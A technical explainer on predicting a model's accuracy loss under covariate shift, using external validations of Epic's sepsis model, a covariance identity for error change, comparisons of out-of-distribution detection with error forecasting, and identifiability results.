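# Whether a model can anticipate its own loss of accuracy under covariate shift

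## Covariate shift, accuracy loss and what counts as a warning

Developers usually measure a machine-learning model's accuracy on examples from the same source as its training data, so the figure may not hold for data from another hospital or a later year. In covariate shift, the simplest version of this problem, the mix of inputs (the covariates) changes, but the probability of each answer for a given input stays the same. Accuracy can still fall, because more of the inputs may be of kinds the model always handled poorly.

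Many models also estimate their own uncertainty. Such an estimate may warn of a loss of accuracy before anyone relies on the model, depending on what the estimate measures and how much users know about the new inputs.

### A sepsis model at new hospitals

Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by a severe inflammatory response to infection. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital record software, offers a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score between 0 and 100 and updates it every few minutes. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model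 scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it at the time.

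Both the patients and the definition of sepsis changed between Epic's development of the model and Michigan's test of it. Michigan Medicine was not among Epic's three development sites, and a university referral hospital may well treat sicker patients than they did, so this looks partly like covariate shift. But Epic had also counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, attributes the gap between the two sets of results to these differences in definition and says Epic's own analysis was not wrong.

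Timing alone can change the figure by more than the whole gap. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) evaluated one model, with one definition of sepsis, on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only scores from before the first sign of treatment, such as an order for a blood culture. Some of the drop occurs because the earlier cut-offs leave the model less data on each patient. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent predictive ability may have come from what clinicians already suspected.

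The definition of sepsis also matters, though less. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates version 2 of Epic's model against three standard definitions on the same 198,494 encounters. Each hospital system trains this version on its own records. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition.

Patient mix may still explain some of the variation in the model's accuracy. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals, in which version 1 did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list the AUROC for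 each of the nine. The two hospitals with sepsis in about 12% of encounters had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56, while the two best, both at 0.72, had sepsis in 4% to 5%. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran version 1 silently at four health systems with a single definition of sepsis and found AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, the higher of which matches what Epic had claimed. These are associations between hospitals, which differ in how they test and treat patients as well as in whom they admit.

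So covariate shift alone cannot explain the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. It probably contributed, but the published data do not show how much. Patel and colleagues pool the external validations of version 1 and report an AUROC of 0.65. They list overfitting to the development data, different populations, drift over time and different alert thresholds as possible causes, but do not separate their effects. Different thresholds cannot be one of the causes, because AUROC does not depend on where a hospital sets its threshold.

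### Populations, weights and conditional error

Separating the effect of patient mix from the rest requires some notation. Let p be the training population, the distribution of inputs on which the developer trained and validated the model, and let q be the test population, the distribution of inputs the model will receive in use. An input x is everything the model receives for one prediction, and y is the right answer. Anyone computing an error rate must first decide what counts as one input. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.82 for version 2 when they counted each hospital stay once, using its highest relevant score, and 0.72 when they counted every score during the stay separately.

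Under covariate shift, q(x) differs from p(x), while p(y|x), the chance of each answer given the input, is the same in both populations. Under label shift, the share of each answer changes but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same, as when influenza becomes more common in winter. Under a change in p(y|x), often called concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, as when a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, point out that a constant p(y|x) is an assumption developers can rarely verify without a dedicated test. We assume for now that it holds.

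Accuracy loss under covariate shift depends on two functions of the input. The conditional error r(x) is the probability that the fixed model is wrong on input x. It depends on the model and on p(y|x), and since neither changes under covariate shift, r is the same function in both populations. The importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is how much more common input x is in the test population than in training. Accuracy loss is the model's error rate on the test population minus its error rate on the training population. The training-population error rate must be estimated from held-out examples, because overfitting can make the model's error lower on the examples it learned from than on new ones, even without a shift.

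Suppose, for example, that inputs come in two kinds, common and rare, and the rare kind becomes more frequent once the model is in use.

| Kind of input | Share in p | Share in q | Weight w | Conditional error r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 60% | 2/3 | 5% |
| Rare | 10% | 40% | 4 | 30% |

The model errs on 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5% of inputs from the training population and 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15% of inputs from the test population. The overall error rate doubles even though the error rate on each kind of input is unchanged.

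### Accuracy loss as a covariance

The general rule behind this arithmetic takes three lines. Write E_p and E_q for averages over the two populations. Suppose that q lies inside the support of p, meaning that every input which can occur in the test population can also occur in training. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns an average over q into a weighted average over p:

E_q[r] = Σ q(x) r(x) = Σ p(x) w(x) r(x) = E_p[w r]

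The weights average to one over the training population, because the shares in q add up to one:

E_p[w] = Σ p(x) w(x) = Σ q(x) = 1

Subtracting the training error, and writing it as E_p[w] E_p[r], gives the accuracy loss:

E_q[r] − E_p[r] = E_p[w r] − E_p[w] E_p[r] = Cov_p(w, r)

For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. In the example, E_p[w r] is 0.9 × 2/3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.30 = 0.15. Subtracting E_p[w] E_p[r] = 1 × 0.075 leaves a covariance of 0.075, the same 7.5 points as before.

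A covariance is positive when two quantities rise together. A shift therefore does harm only if it moves weight towards inputs on which the model errs more, and its sheer size does not settle the matter. A covariance also equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, so

accuracy loss = corr_p(w, r) × sd_p(w) × sd_p(r)

The standard deviation of w measures how much the mix of inputs has changed. In the example it is 1, and the standard deviation of r is 0.075. The correlation is 1 because there are only two kinds of input and the one with more errors gains weight.

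Suppose that half of the common inputs in training were morning cases and half were evening cases, each with 5% error. In use, all the common inputs arrive in the evening, while rare cases remain 10% of all inputs. The weights are 0 for morning, 2 for evening and 1 for rare cases. Their standard deviation is 0.95, almost as large as in the harmful shift, and nearly half of the training population no longer appears. The error rate is still 7.5%. A shift that leaves the average of r unchanged does not reduce accuracy, however conspicuous it is. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which tests whether an input came from a distribution other than the training one, is therefore a different task from forecasting errors. A shift can even improve accuracy. If rare cases fell from 10% to 2% of inputs, the error rate would drop to 5.5%.

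Measured shifts also vary in their effect on accuracy. In *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift*, Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) trained models to rate breast density on mammograms from one type of scanner. Accuracy was 70% on that type, 68% on a second and 51% on another. In the same study, a skin lesion model's accuracy rose from 37% on the atlas that supplied its training images to 51% on a different atlas. It is uncertain whether p(y|x) stayed fixed in these cases, since two atlases may label lesions differently, but the direction and size of the effect are hard to predict from a change of equipment or source alone.

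The identity also shows that a warning requires an estimate of r and some knowledge of w. In the running example, if a developer knows r exactly but has no idea how common rare cases will be, the error rate in use could be anything from 5% to 30%. If the developer instead knows the weights exactly but only the overall training error of 7.5%, without its division between the two kinds of input, the test error could be anything from 5%, if all the errors fall on common cases, to 30%, if they all fall on rare cases. The two ranges match by coincidence, and both are far too wide to act on.

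The identity fails outside the support of p, because computing w there would require dividing by zero and no training example gives direct evidence about r. If a tenth of the test inputs were of an entirely new kind and the rest followed the training mix, the error rate would be 6.75% plus a tenth of the error rate on the new inputs, which is unknown and could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

### Uncertainty estimates and calibration

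An uncertainty estimate is any number, computed without the true answer, that is meant to be higher where the model is more likely to be wrong. It is the natural way to estimate r. Some models attach a probability to each answer. Others give a score that has to be converted to a probability. For example, a score of 60 from Epic's version 2 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

A model is calibrated on a population if its confidence matches the share of answers it gets right on that population. In the running example, a model that assigns 92.5% confidence to every input is calibrated on the training population, where its accuracy is 92.5%. On the test population its accuracy falls to 85%, but its confidence stays at 92.5%. A model that assigns 95% confidence to common inputs and 70% to rare ones is calibrated on both populations. Its average confidence on the test population is 0.6 × 95% +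 0.4 × 70% = 85%, which equals its accuracy. Both models would pass a calibration check that only compares confidence with accuracy on training data, but only the second can warn of the accuracy loss, because its average confidence falls with its accuracy.

A model's calibration depends on how the outcome is defined as well as on the inputs. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on the same patients under three definitions of sepsis. Its calibration error was 0.05 under the definition they had trained it on, and 0.06 and 0.07 under the other two.

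Researchers often divide uncertainty by its cause. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or knowledge, and more examples of the right kind reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from answers that vary even for the same input, so more data of the same sort does not remove it. Either could explain the 30% error on rare inputs. The model may have seen too few of them, or the answers may be ambiguous. The University of Michigan suggests that one reason for the weak results at hospitals with sicker patients may be that sepsis is hard to tell from these patients' other signs and symptoms. Two near-identical records could then end in different diagnoses. Collecting more cases may fix a lack of data, but real ambiguity calls for a new measurement. The distinction does not affect the accuracy loss, since r includes errors from both causes. An estimate that tracks only how unfamiliar an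 input is will therefore miss familiar inputs whose answers are unpredictable.

### Kinds of warning and how to judge them

The word "warning" covers several outputs, and a method can be good at one of them and useless for another.

With a score for each input, a user such as a clinician can check the most doubtful answers first. AUROC can measure how well the score ranks errors ahead of right answers, with the model's errors treated as the positive cases, as the patients with sepsis were. It does not measure whether the scores are at the right level, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. AUROC can also rise while the model's accuracy falls. In the running example, suppose a score marks rare inputs as doubtful and common ones as safe. On the training population, rare inputs make up 40% of the errors and 7.6% of the right answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.66. On the test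 population, they make up 80% of the errors and 33% of the right answers, and the AUROC rises to 0.74 while the error rate doubles. The covariance identity does not apply to AUROC, because AUROC compares pairs of inputs and is not an average over single ones. The same caution applies to the sepsis figures. Patient mix can move an AUROC up or down even when r is fixed, and a fall of 0.15 in AUROC does not translate into any particular rise in the error rate.

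An estimate for a population is a single number, such as "expect 15% errors at this hospital". Its quality is measured by absolute error, the distance between the estimated and the true accuracy, and judging an estimator takes more than one shift. The simplest estimator averages the model's stated confidence over the new inputs. Lu and colleagues found that this average, without recalibration, missed the true accuracy by 19.2 percentage points on the mammography scanner where accuracy had fallen by only 2, so assuming no change would have been far more accurate. On tissue slides from a second hospital, where accuracy fell from 99% to 85%, the same estimator did better than assuming no change, missing by 9.8 points rather than 14.

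Absolute error also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, though the difference matters to users. If the true error rate is 15%, estimates of 10% and 20% are equally far off, but the first could persuade a hospital to install a model that performs worse than promised. Overestimates of accuracy should therefore be counted separately. Lu and colleagues found that estimated accuracy was too high across methods and model designs, and that rescaling the models' confidence using labelled data from the original source reduced the problem.

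An alarm gives a yes-or-no answer to whether accuracy has fallen by more than some tolerable amount. An alarm that always sounds detects every harmful shift, so a detection rate is meaningful only at a fixed false alarm rate, where a false alarm is one that sounds although accuracy has not fallen. A monitor that checks once a week with a 5% false alarm rate will average between two and three false alarms a year. Dolin and colleagues distinguish two statistical tests that are easily confused in monitoring systems. The null hypothesis of the first is that the data have the same distribution as before. The null hypothesis of the second is that performance has dropped by no more than a threshold τ, which the user chooses based on what would matter clinically. A 5% error guarantee on the first test applies only when nothing has changed. Given a few thousand inputs from the morning-and-evening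 shift described above, a reasonable test of the first kind would sound an alarm almost every time, and all of those alarms would be false because accuracy had not fallen.

### Before, at and after release

The information available for a warning depends on when the warning is needed. Before anyone has seen a test input, a developer has the model, labelled data from p and perhaps a description of where the model will be used. These support at most a conditional forecast. In the running example, the error rate is 5% + 25% × s, where s is the share of rare inputs, and someone has to supply s. Epic was in roughly this position with a hospital it had no data from. A buyer could not work out from a single range of AUROC values from three sites how a different mix of patients would change the figure.

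With an unlabelled test sample, meaning inputs from the test population without their correct answers, s can be estimated by counting. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, the observed share will usually be within 3 percentage points of the true share, which gives the error rate to within about 0.8 points if the estimate of r is right. Hospitals can gather such a sample by running a model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did between March and August 2024, when they stored the scores in the record but hid them from clinicians. For sepsis, the correct answers are known soon afterwards, so hospitals can measure accuracy directly instead of forecasting it. Patel and colleagues recommend this direct measurement as a minimum before clinical use. Forecasts from unlabelled inputs matter most where labels are slow or expensive to obtain.

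After release, a model keeps receiving inputs, some with labels, and the task changes from anticipating a loss of accuracy to detecting one that may already have hurt someone. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. The labels also become less reliable once people act on the model's output. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, a case counts as sepsis only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, so a false alert can produce the label that makes it look correct.

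## How forecasting errors differs from detecting unfamiliar inputs

Labels often arrive late or never, so many monitoring systems check whether new inputs resemble the training data and treat any departure as a warning. This is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It tests whether an input x came from another distribution, but someone about to rely on the model wants to know whether the model will be wrong on x.

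Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a perfect monitor for each task. The perfect OOD monitor outputs 1 for every input from outside the training distribution and 0 for the rest. The perfect error monitor outputs 1 for every input the model answers incorrectly and 0 for the rest. Only the error monitor's definition involves the model, so training a better model on the same data changes the perfect error monitor but not the perfect OOD monitor.

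### What each answer depends on

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe the detector's task in terms of probability. A share α of the inputs comes from another distribution and the rest from the training distribution. The detector, which has seen only training inputs, has to decide where each one came from. If the other distribution is the test population q, Bayes' rule gives

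P(x came from q) = α q(x) / (α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x)) = α w(x) / (α w(x) + 1 − α)

This probability rises with the importance weight w and does not involve r(x), which is the best possible error forecast for x. An OOD score can therefore replace an error forecast only to the extent that w and r rise together, which is also the condition for a shift to be harmful. In the morning-and-evening shift, the weights were 2 for evening cases and 1 for rare cases, so an ideal OOD detector would give evening cases, with 5% error, a higher score than rare cases, with 30% error.

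It can also be impossible to tell where an input came from. Suppose that half of the inputs in the running example come from p and half from q. A rare input then came from q with probability 80%, and a common one with probability 40%. Even a detector that knew both populations fully would be wrong 35% of the time. Garov and Chaudhuri note that no detector can be perfect when the supports overlap. They also prove that separate supports are not enough to make detection learnable, because any finite sample of training inputs is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions. Detection becomes learnable under further assumptions, for instance that a fixed minimum distance separates the two supports.

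### The four combinations

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the model can be right or wrong on it, which gives four cases. Guérin and colleagues illustrate all four with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. As they brightened the photographs in steps, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The last column below gives each case's share of the test population in the running example, counting the rare inputs as unfamiliar.

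| Combination | Example | Share in q |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and right | An unaltered cat that the network labels a cat | 57% |
| Familiar and wrong | An unaltered frog that the network mislabels | 3% |
| Unfamiliar and right | A very bright cat that the network still labels a cat | 28% |
| Unfamiliar and wrong | A brightened ship that the network labels a plane | 12% |

A monitor that rejected every rare input would catch 12 of the 15 errors in each 100 inputs, but it would miss the other 3 and reject 28 right answers. Guérin and colleagues base their case against OOD monitors on these two kinds of mistake. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well makes the system less available, and accepting familiar inputs that the model gets wrong makes the system less safe.

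They also object that the boundary of "unfamiliar" is arbitrary. After the first increase in brightness, the network was still right on four photographs in five, and the definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) does not specify whether a monitor should reject photographs that bright. It is much clearer whether the network's answer is right, although a photograph can become so bright that people disagree about what it shows.

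### Equal distance, unequal harm

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, use an example with one input variable to answer the suggestion that a monitor should measure how far an input lies from the training data and reject only the distant ones. They give the example in words, and the numbers here come from a curve in one of their experiments. The probability that the right answer is "yes" is σ(10x − 5), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). It rises from 0.7% at x = 0 through 50% at x = 0.5 to 99.3% at x = 1. The best possible model answers "yes" whenever x exceeds 0.5, the decision boundary. Test inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

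One developer has training data only from the middle half of the range, between 0.25 and 0.75, and another has data only from the two outer quarters. Each training set covers only half of the test range. In both cases the average test input is 0.0625 from the nearest training region, so the two shifts are the same size when measured by distance.

Even the best model errs at x with probability σ(−10|x − 0.5|), because the less likely answer sometimes occurs. Its average error rate is 24.6% over the middle half and 2.9% over the outer quarters. The table assumes that each model has plenty of data and switches from "no" to "yes" only once.

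| Training data | Error on training population | Error on the unfamiliar half | Error on all test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half | 24.6% | 2.9% | 13.7% |
| Outer quarters | 2.9% | 24.6% to 50% | 13.7% to 26.4% |

The developer with data from the middle has located the boundary. In use, the model's error rate falls by almost half, and a distance monitor would flag exactly the inputs that the model handles best. The developer with data from the outer quarters has a model that looks excellent in validation, but any boundary between 0.25 and 0.75 would have given the same 2.9% error rate. In use, this model's error rate rises by a factor of roughly five or more, and the distance monitor's flags are useful.

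Most of this damage would remain even with a perfectly placed boundary, because the answers near it are unpredictable. This unpredictability accounts for the rise to 13.7%, and the missing training data adds at most another 12.7 points. A developer who knew that the true curve was logistic could work out the boundary from the outer quarters alone, but would need about six times as many examples for the same precision. A flexible neural network does not have that assumption built in.

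Slavutsky and Blei ran a version of the harmful case, leaving out training inputs between 0.3 and 0.7. Two of the three existing distance-aware methods they tested were more uncertain at the edges, where training data was plentiful, than in the unseen middle. Their own method, which adapts its prior to the test inputs, was most uncertain in the middle. This was one small synthetic dataset, but it shows that even distance-aware methods can be more uncertain about familiar inputs than unfamiliar ones.

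### What happens when researchers score both tasks

Guérin and colleagues measured how many of a network's errors a perfect OOD detector would miss. They paired each of three image datasets with nine sets of unfamiliar images, which contained new classes, covariate shifts such as blur, or adversarial attacks (small alterations designed to fool a network). Testing two network designs on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. The researchers knew where every image came from, so they could simulate perfect detection and count the missed errors. With new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the scenarios. Under covariate shifts and attacks, it missed more and also rejected many correct answers.

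These figures depend heavily on how many unfamiliar inputs the test contains. Suppose a model errs on 10% of familiar inputs and on every input from a new class. If half of all inputs belong to the new class, perfect OOD detection catches 91% of the errors, but if only a tenth do, it catches 53%. Benchmarks with large shares of unfamiliar images therefore make OOD detection look safer than it would be in most deployments.

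The two tasks also require training the monitor differently. An OOD monitor should accept every training example, including those the model gets wrong, while an error monitor should not learn to treat those as safe. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified training images before fitting one simple monitor, the monitor caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with almost no change in precision. They also found that six existing monitors ranked differently on OOD detection than on catching errors.

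*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) is a broader comparison of methods for failure detection, which means flagging individual wrong predictions. Four groups of researchers had been working on this problem under different names, each with its own tests. The study ran the same tests on methods from all four groups, using six image datasets with corrupted images, unseen subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes.

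Its main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). This is the error rate among the predictions that remain after the least trusted are rejected, averaged over all possible cut-offs, so lower is better. AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as the ranking of its errors, whereas AUROC can rise while accuracy falls.

None of the methods from the literature beat the simplest baseline, softmax confidence, across the range of shifts. Softmax confidence is the highest probability that the network assigns to any class. Mahalanobis distance, another method, measures how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from the average for each class. On unseen subtypes of known classes in the BREEDS dataset, the AURC was 10.5% for softmax confidence and 15.9% for Mahalanobis distance (lower is better). Out-of-distribution detection methods led mainly on new classes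 that had little in common with the training classes. Jaeger and colleagues also found that standard 32-bit arithmetic weakens the softmax baseline by rounding many confidences near 1 to exactly 1, which erases their order. On familiar BREEDS images, switching to 64 bits raised one network's AUROC for spotting errors from 0.89 to 0.94.

The same pattern appears in newer work on models that combine several kinds of input. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested networks that recognise human actions from video and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. On the HMDB51 dataset, the Energy score, a popular OOD measure, was better than softmax confidence at detecting clips from other datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.93 against 0.90. It was worse at detecting the network's own errors, with 0.85 against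 0.88. The networks in the two tests differed slightly, with accuracies of 87.2% and 86.2%. Softmax confidence was also better at detecting errors on two of the other three datasets, and the two measures were almost level on the third.

A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits to probabilities. The Energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so it depends on their overall size, whereas softmax confidence depends only on the differences between them. An input with logits 10, 10 and 0 has an Energy score of 10.7, which suggests that it is familiar, but a confidence of only 50% because two classes are tied. An input with logits 5, 0 and 0 has a lower Energy score, 5.0, but a confidence of 99%. The tied input is more likely to be misclassified, and only softmax confidence reflects that.

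The two goals don't always conflict. Liu and colleagues propose a training method that improved failure detection and, on average, OOD detection on HMDB51. But doing well on one task is not evidence that a method will do well on the other.

### When a fault becomes a merit

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, accept that finding inputs from other distributions can be a worthwhile goal, but argue that the usual OOD detection methods detect other properties instead. Feature-based methods, such as Mahalanobis distance, detect atypical internal representations. Logit-based methods, such as softmax confidence, detect uncertainty about which of the known labels to choose.

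Their evidence on feature-based methods includes a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It never had to learn what separates cats from dogs, so its representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. For logit-based methods, they looked at ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Networks were much more uncertain about these than about other ImageNet photographs, although both came from the training distribution. The AUROC for distinguishing these photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6.

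Some of these faults are useful for forecasting errors. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse may have only one official label, and a network that names the other object will be marked wrong. High uncertainty is therefore appropriate, even though an OOD benchmark would count it as a false alarm. Low uncertainty is also appropriate on an unfamiliar input that the network handles well, such as the very bright cat. Li and colleagues point out that developers design networks to give the same output under certain changes, such as when an object moves across the picture. If neither the output nor the right answer changes, the error rate cannot change either, and a warning would be false.

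Confident mistakes are a problem for both tasks. A dog that looks like a cat to the network is both unfamiliar and misclassified, yet the network's representation and confidence can both appear normal. A logit-based score is more relevant to error forecasting than a distance-based one, but its forecasts may still be inaccurate on a new population.

Li and colleagues show that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as a model sees more data from a familiar distribution, which makes it less useful for detecting inputs from other distributions. The decline is justified on familiar inputs, because the model has less left to learn about them, but it is dangerous on inputs from a new class.

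Trying to improve OOD detection can make error forecasting harder. In outlier exposure, developers train a model to be uncertain on a collection of unrelated inputs. In experiments by Li and colleagues, this improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%. Liu and colleagues explain that it also brings the confidence scores of familiar inputs closer together, which makes right and wrong answers harder to separate.

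### Testing whole populations

Monitoring systems often use two-sample tests, which compare whole samples instead of judging single inputs. The null hypothesis is that the distribution has not changed. If it has changed in a way the test is sensitive to, the chance of an alarm approaches 100% as the samples grow, however small the change. Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many inputs.

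Suppose that morning cases go from 50% to 51% of the common inputs in the running example, while rare cases stay at 10% of all inputs. The error rate remains 7.5%, so the shift is harmless. But a standard test of the share of morning cases, at the 5% level, would flag the shift 7% of the time with 1,000 inputs from each population, 25% of the time with 10,000 and 98% of the time with 100,000.

Such tests can detect large harmful shifts from few inputs. With 50 inputs from each population, a test of the share of rare inputs would detect the rise from 10% to 40% more than nine times in ten. But with 100,000 inputs, both this shift and the harmless one trigger alarms, and the p-values do not show which is harmful. The null hypothesis causes this problem, since an estimate of the accuracy loss would only become more precise with more data.

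*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) was an influential early comparison of these tests on images. In its experiments, the best approach was to compare an already trained classifier's outputs across the two samples. This approach ignores shifts that don't affect the outputs, but a shift that does affect them can still be harmless, for instance if easy cases become more common. The paper treated whether a shift is harmful as a separate question from whether one has occurred, and later researchers have built monitors meant to ignore harmless shifts.

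### New classes

OOD detection is most justified when none of the classes a model can predict is correct. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs cannot label an aeroplane correctly, so r(x) = 1 for every aeroplane, and rejecting them all discards no correct predictions. In the new-class scenarios of Guérin and colleagues, the model had misclassified every image that the perfect OOD detector rejected.

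Softmax confidence is poorly suited to inputs from new classes because the probabilities of the listed classes must add up to 100%, so none can be assigned to "none of these". A new class also lies outside the support of the training distribution p, so detecting that an input is unfamiliar adds information that an error estimate from the training population lacks.

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) describes OOD detection as aiming to accept inputs from the training distribution and reject new classes. It states no aim for OOD detection under covariate shift. The broader version of failure detection, which the paper credits to Jaeger and colleagues, aims to accept correct answers on both familiar and covariate-shifted inputs, and to reject wrong answers and new classes.

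Detecting new classes remains difficult. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, and the logit-based methods accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Adding an "other" class helps only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the model later receives. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then classified bottles and cans correctly as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

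## What must stay fixed for accuracy loss to be knowable

The forecasts so far mostly depend on the assumption of covariate shift, that p(y|x) is the same in training and in use. Unlabelled inputs cannot confirm this assumption, and replacing it with a different one can change the forecast from a loss of accuracy to an improvement.

### One mix of inputs, two error rates

Suppose a clinic's model diagnoses influenza from a single input x, which is 1 if the patient has a fever and 0 otherwise. Half of the patients in the training population have influenza (y = 1). Fever occurs in 90% of patients with influenza and 30% of the others, so 60% of all patients have a fever. The model predicts y = x. It is wrong for the 10% of influenza patients without a fever and the 30% of other patients with one, so its error rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

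After deployment, the share of patients with a fever rises from 60% to 78%, perhaps because a nurse has started sending home some of the patients without a fever. The nurse selects patients by x alone, so p(y|x) stays fixed. The model is still wrong for 25% of patients with a fever and 12.5% of those without, so its overall error rate rises to 0.78 × 25% + 0.22 × 12.5% = 22.25%.

An influenza outbreak could produce the same rise in fevers. Fever would still occur in 90% of patients with influenza and 30% of those without it, so p(x|y) stays fixed and this is label shift. If π is the share of patients with influenza, the overall fever rate is 90% × π + 30% × (1 − π) = 78%, so π = 80%. The error rate falls to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

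| | Training | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Patients with influenza | 50% | 61.25% | 80% |
| Error with a fever | 25% | 25% | 7.7% |
| Error without a fever | 12.5% | 12.5% | 36.4% |
| Overall error | 20% | 22.25% | 14% |

A larger unlabelled sample would only measure the 78% more precisely. It would not show which explanation is right.

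### The identifiability proposition

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this result. They assume the developer knows p(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and answers in training, and q(x), the distribution of inputs in use, which is far more than any real developer knows. Accuracy is identifiable if only one value is consistent with everything known. They prove (Proposition 1) that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in use is identifiable if and only if the known distributions, together with any assumptions about the shift, leave a single possible q(y|x), the distribution of answers given the input in use.

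One direction of the proof is short. If only one q(y|x) is possible, the error rate follows by averaging the classifier's errors over q(x). For the other direction, suppose that two versions, q(y|x) and q′(y|x), both fit what is known, and that there are two possible answers, 0 and 1. Build a classifier that answers 0 wherever q gives answer 1 the higher probability, and 1 wherever q′ does. At every input where the two versions differ, this classifier errs more often under q, so its two possible error rates differ by

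Σ q(x) |q(1|x) − q′(1|x)|

which is above zero. In the clinic, influenza is more likely in the outbreak than under covariate shift, whether or not the patient has a fever. The classifier from the proof would therefore give every patient the same answer, "no influenza" if q is the outbreak. Its error rate would be the share of patients with influenza, either 80% or 61.25%.

Covariate shift satisfies the proposition because it sets q(y|x) equal to p(y|x). Label shift also satisfies it when the developer can infer π from the inputs, since π determines q(y|x). But if fever were equally common with and without influenza, every value of π would give the same share of fevers, and the developer would learn nothing about π.

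No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift. Any method gives one estimate for a given set of known facts, but those facts can be consistent with two different true error rates. In the clinic example, a method that gives the right error rate in the nurse case gives the wrong one in the outbreak case, and a compromise forecast of 18% is off by about 4 points in both.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with inputs drawn from two overlapping bell curves, one for each answer. Their claim that covariate shift and label shift give different error rates for every classifier is too strong, because the rates are the same if the two answers are equally common in training and the classifier switches answers midway between the curves. The same would be true in the clinic if fever occurred in 80% of influenza patients and 20% of the others, because the model would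 then err on 20% of every group of patients. The corollary still holds, since it needs only one classifier with two possible error rates.

Weaker assumptions give only a range for the error rate. If q(y|x) can be anything, the clinic's error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the chance of influenza has changed by at most 5 percentage points both for patients with a fever and for patients without one, the error rate must be within 5 percentage points of 22.25%.

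### Where training has no data

Importance weighting also requires the support of q to lie within the support of p, a condition that Garg and colleagues include in their definition of covariate shift. Outside the support of p, even a perfect record of the training population does not determine r(x), so a forecast can only give a range, as in the earlier example of an entirely new kind of input.

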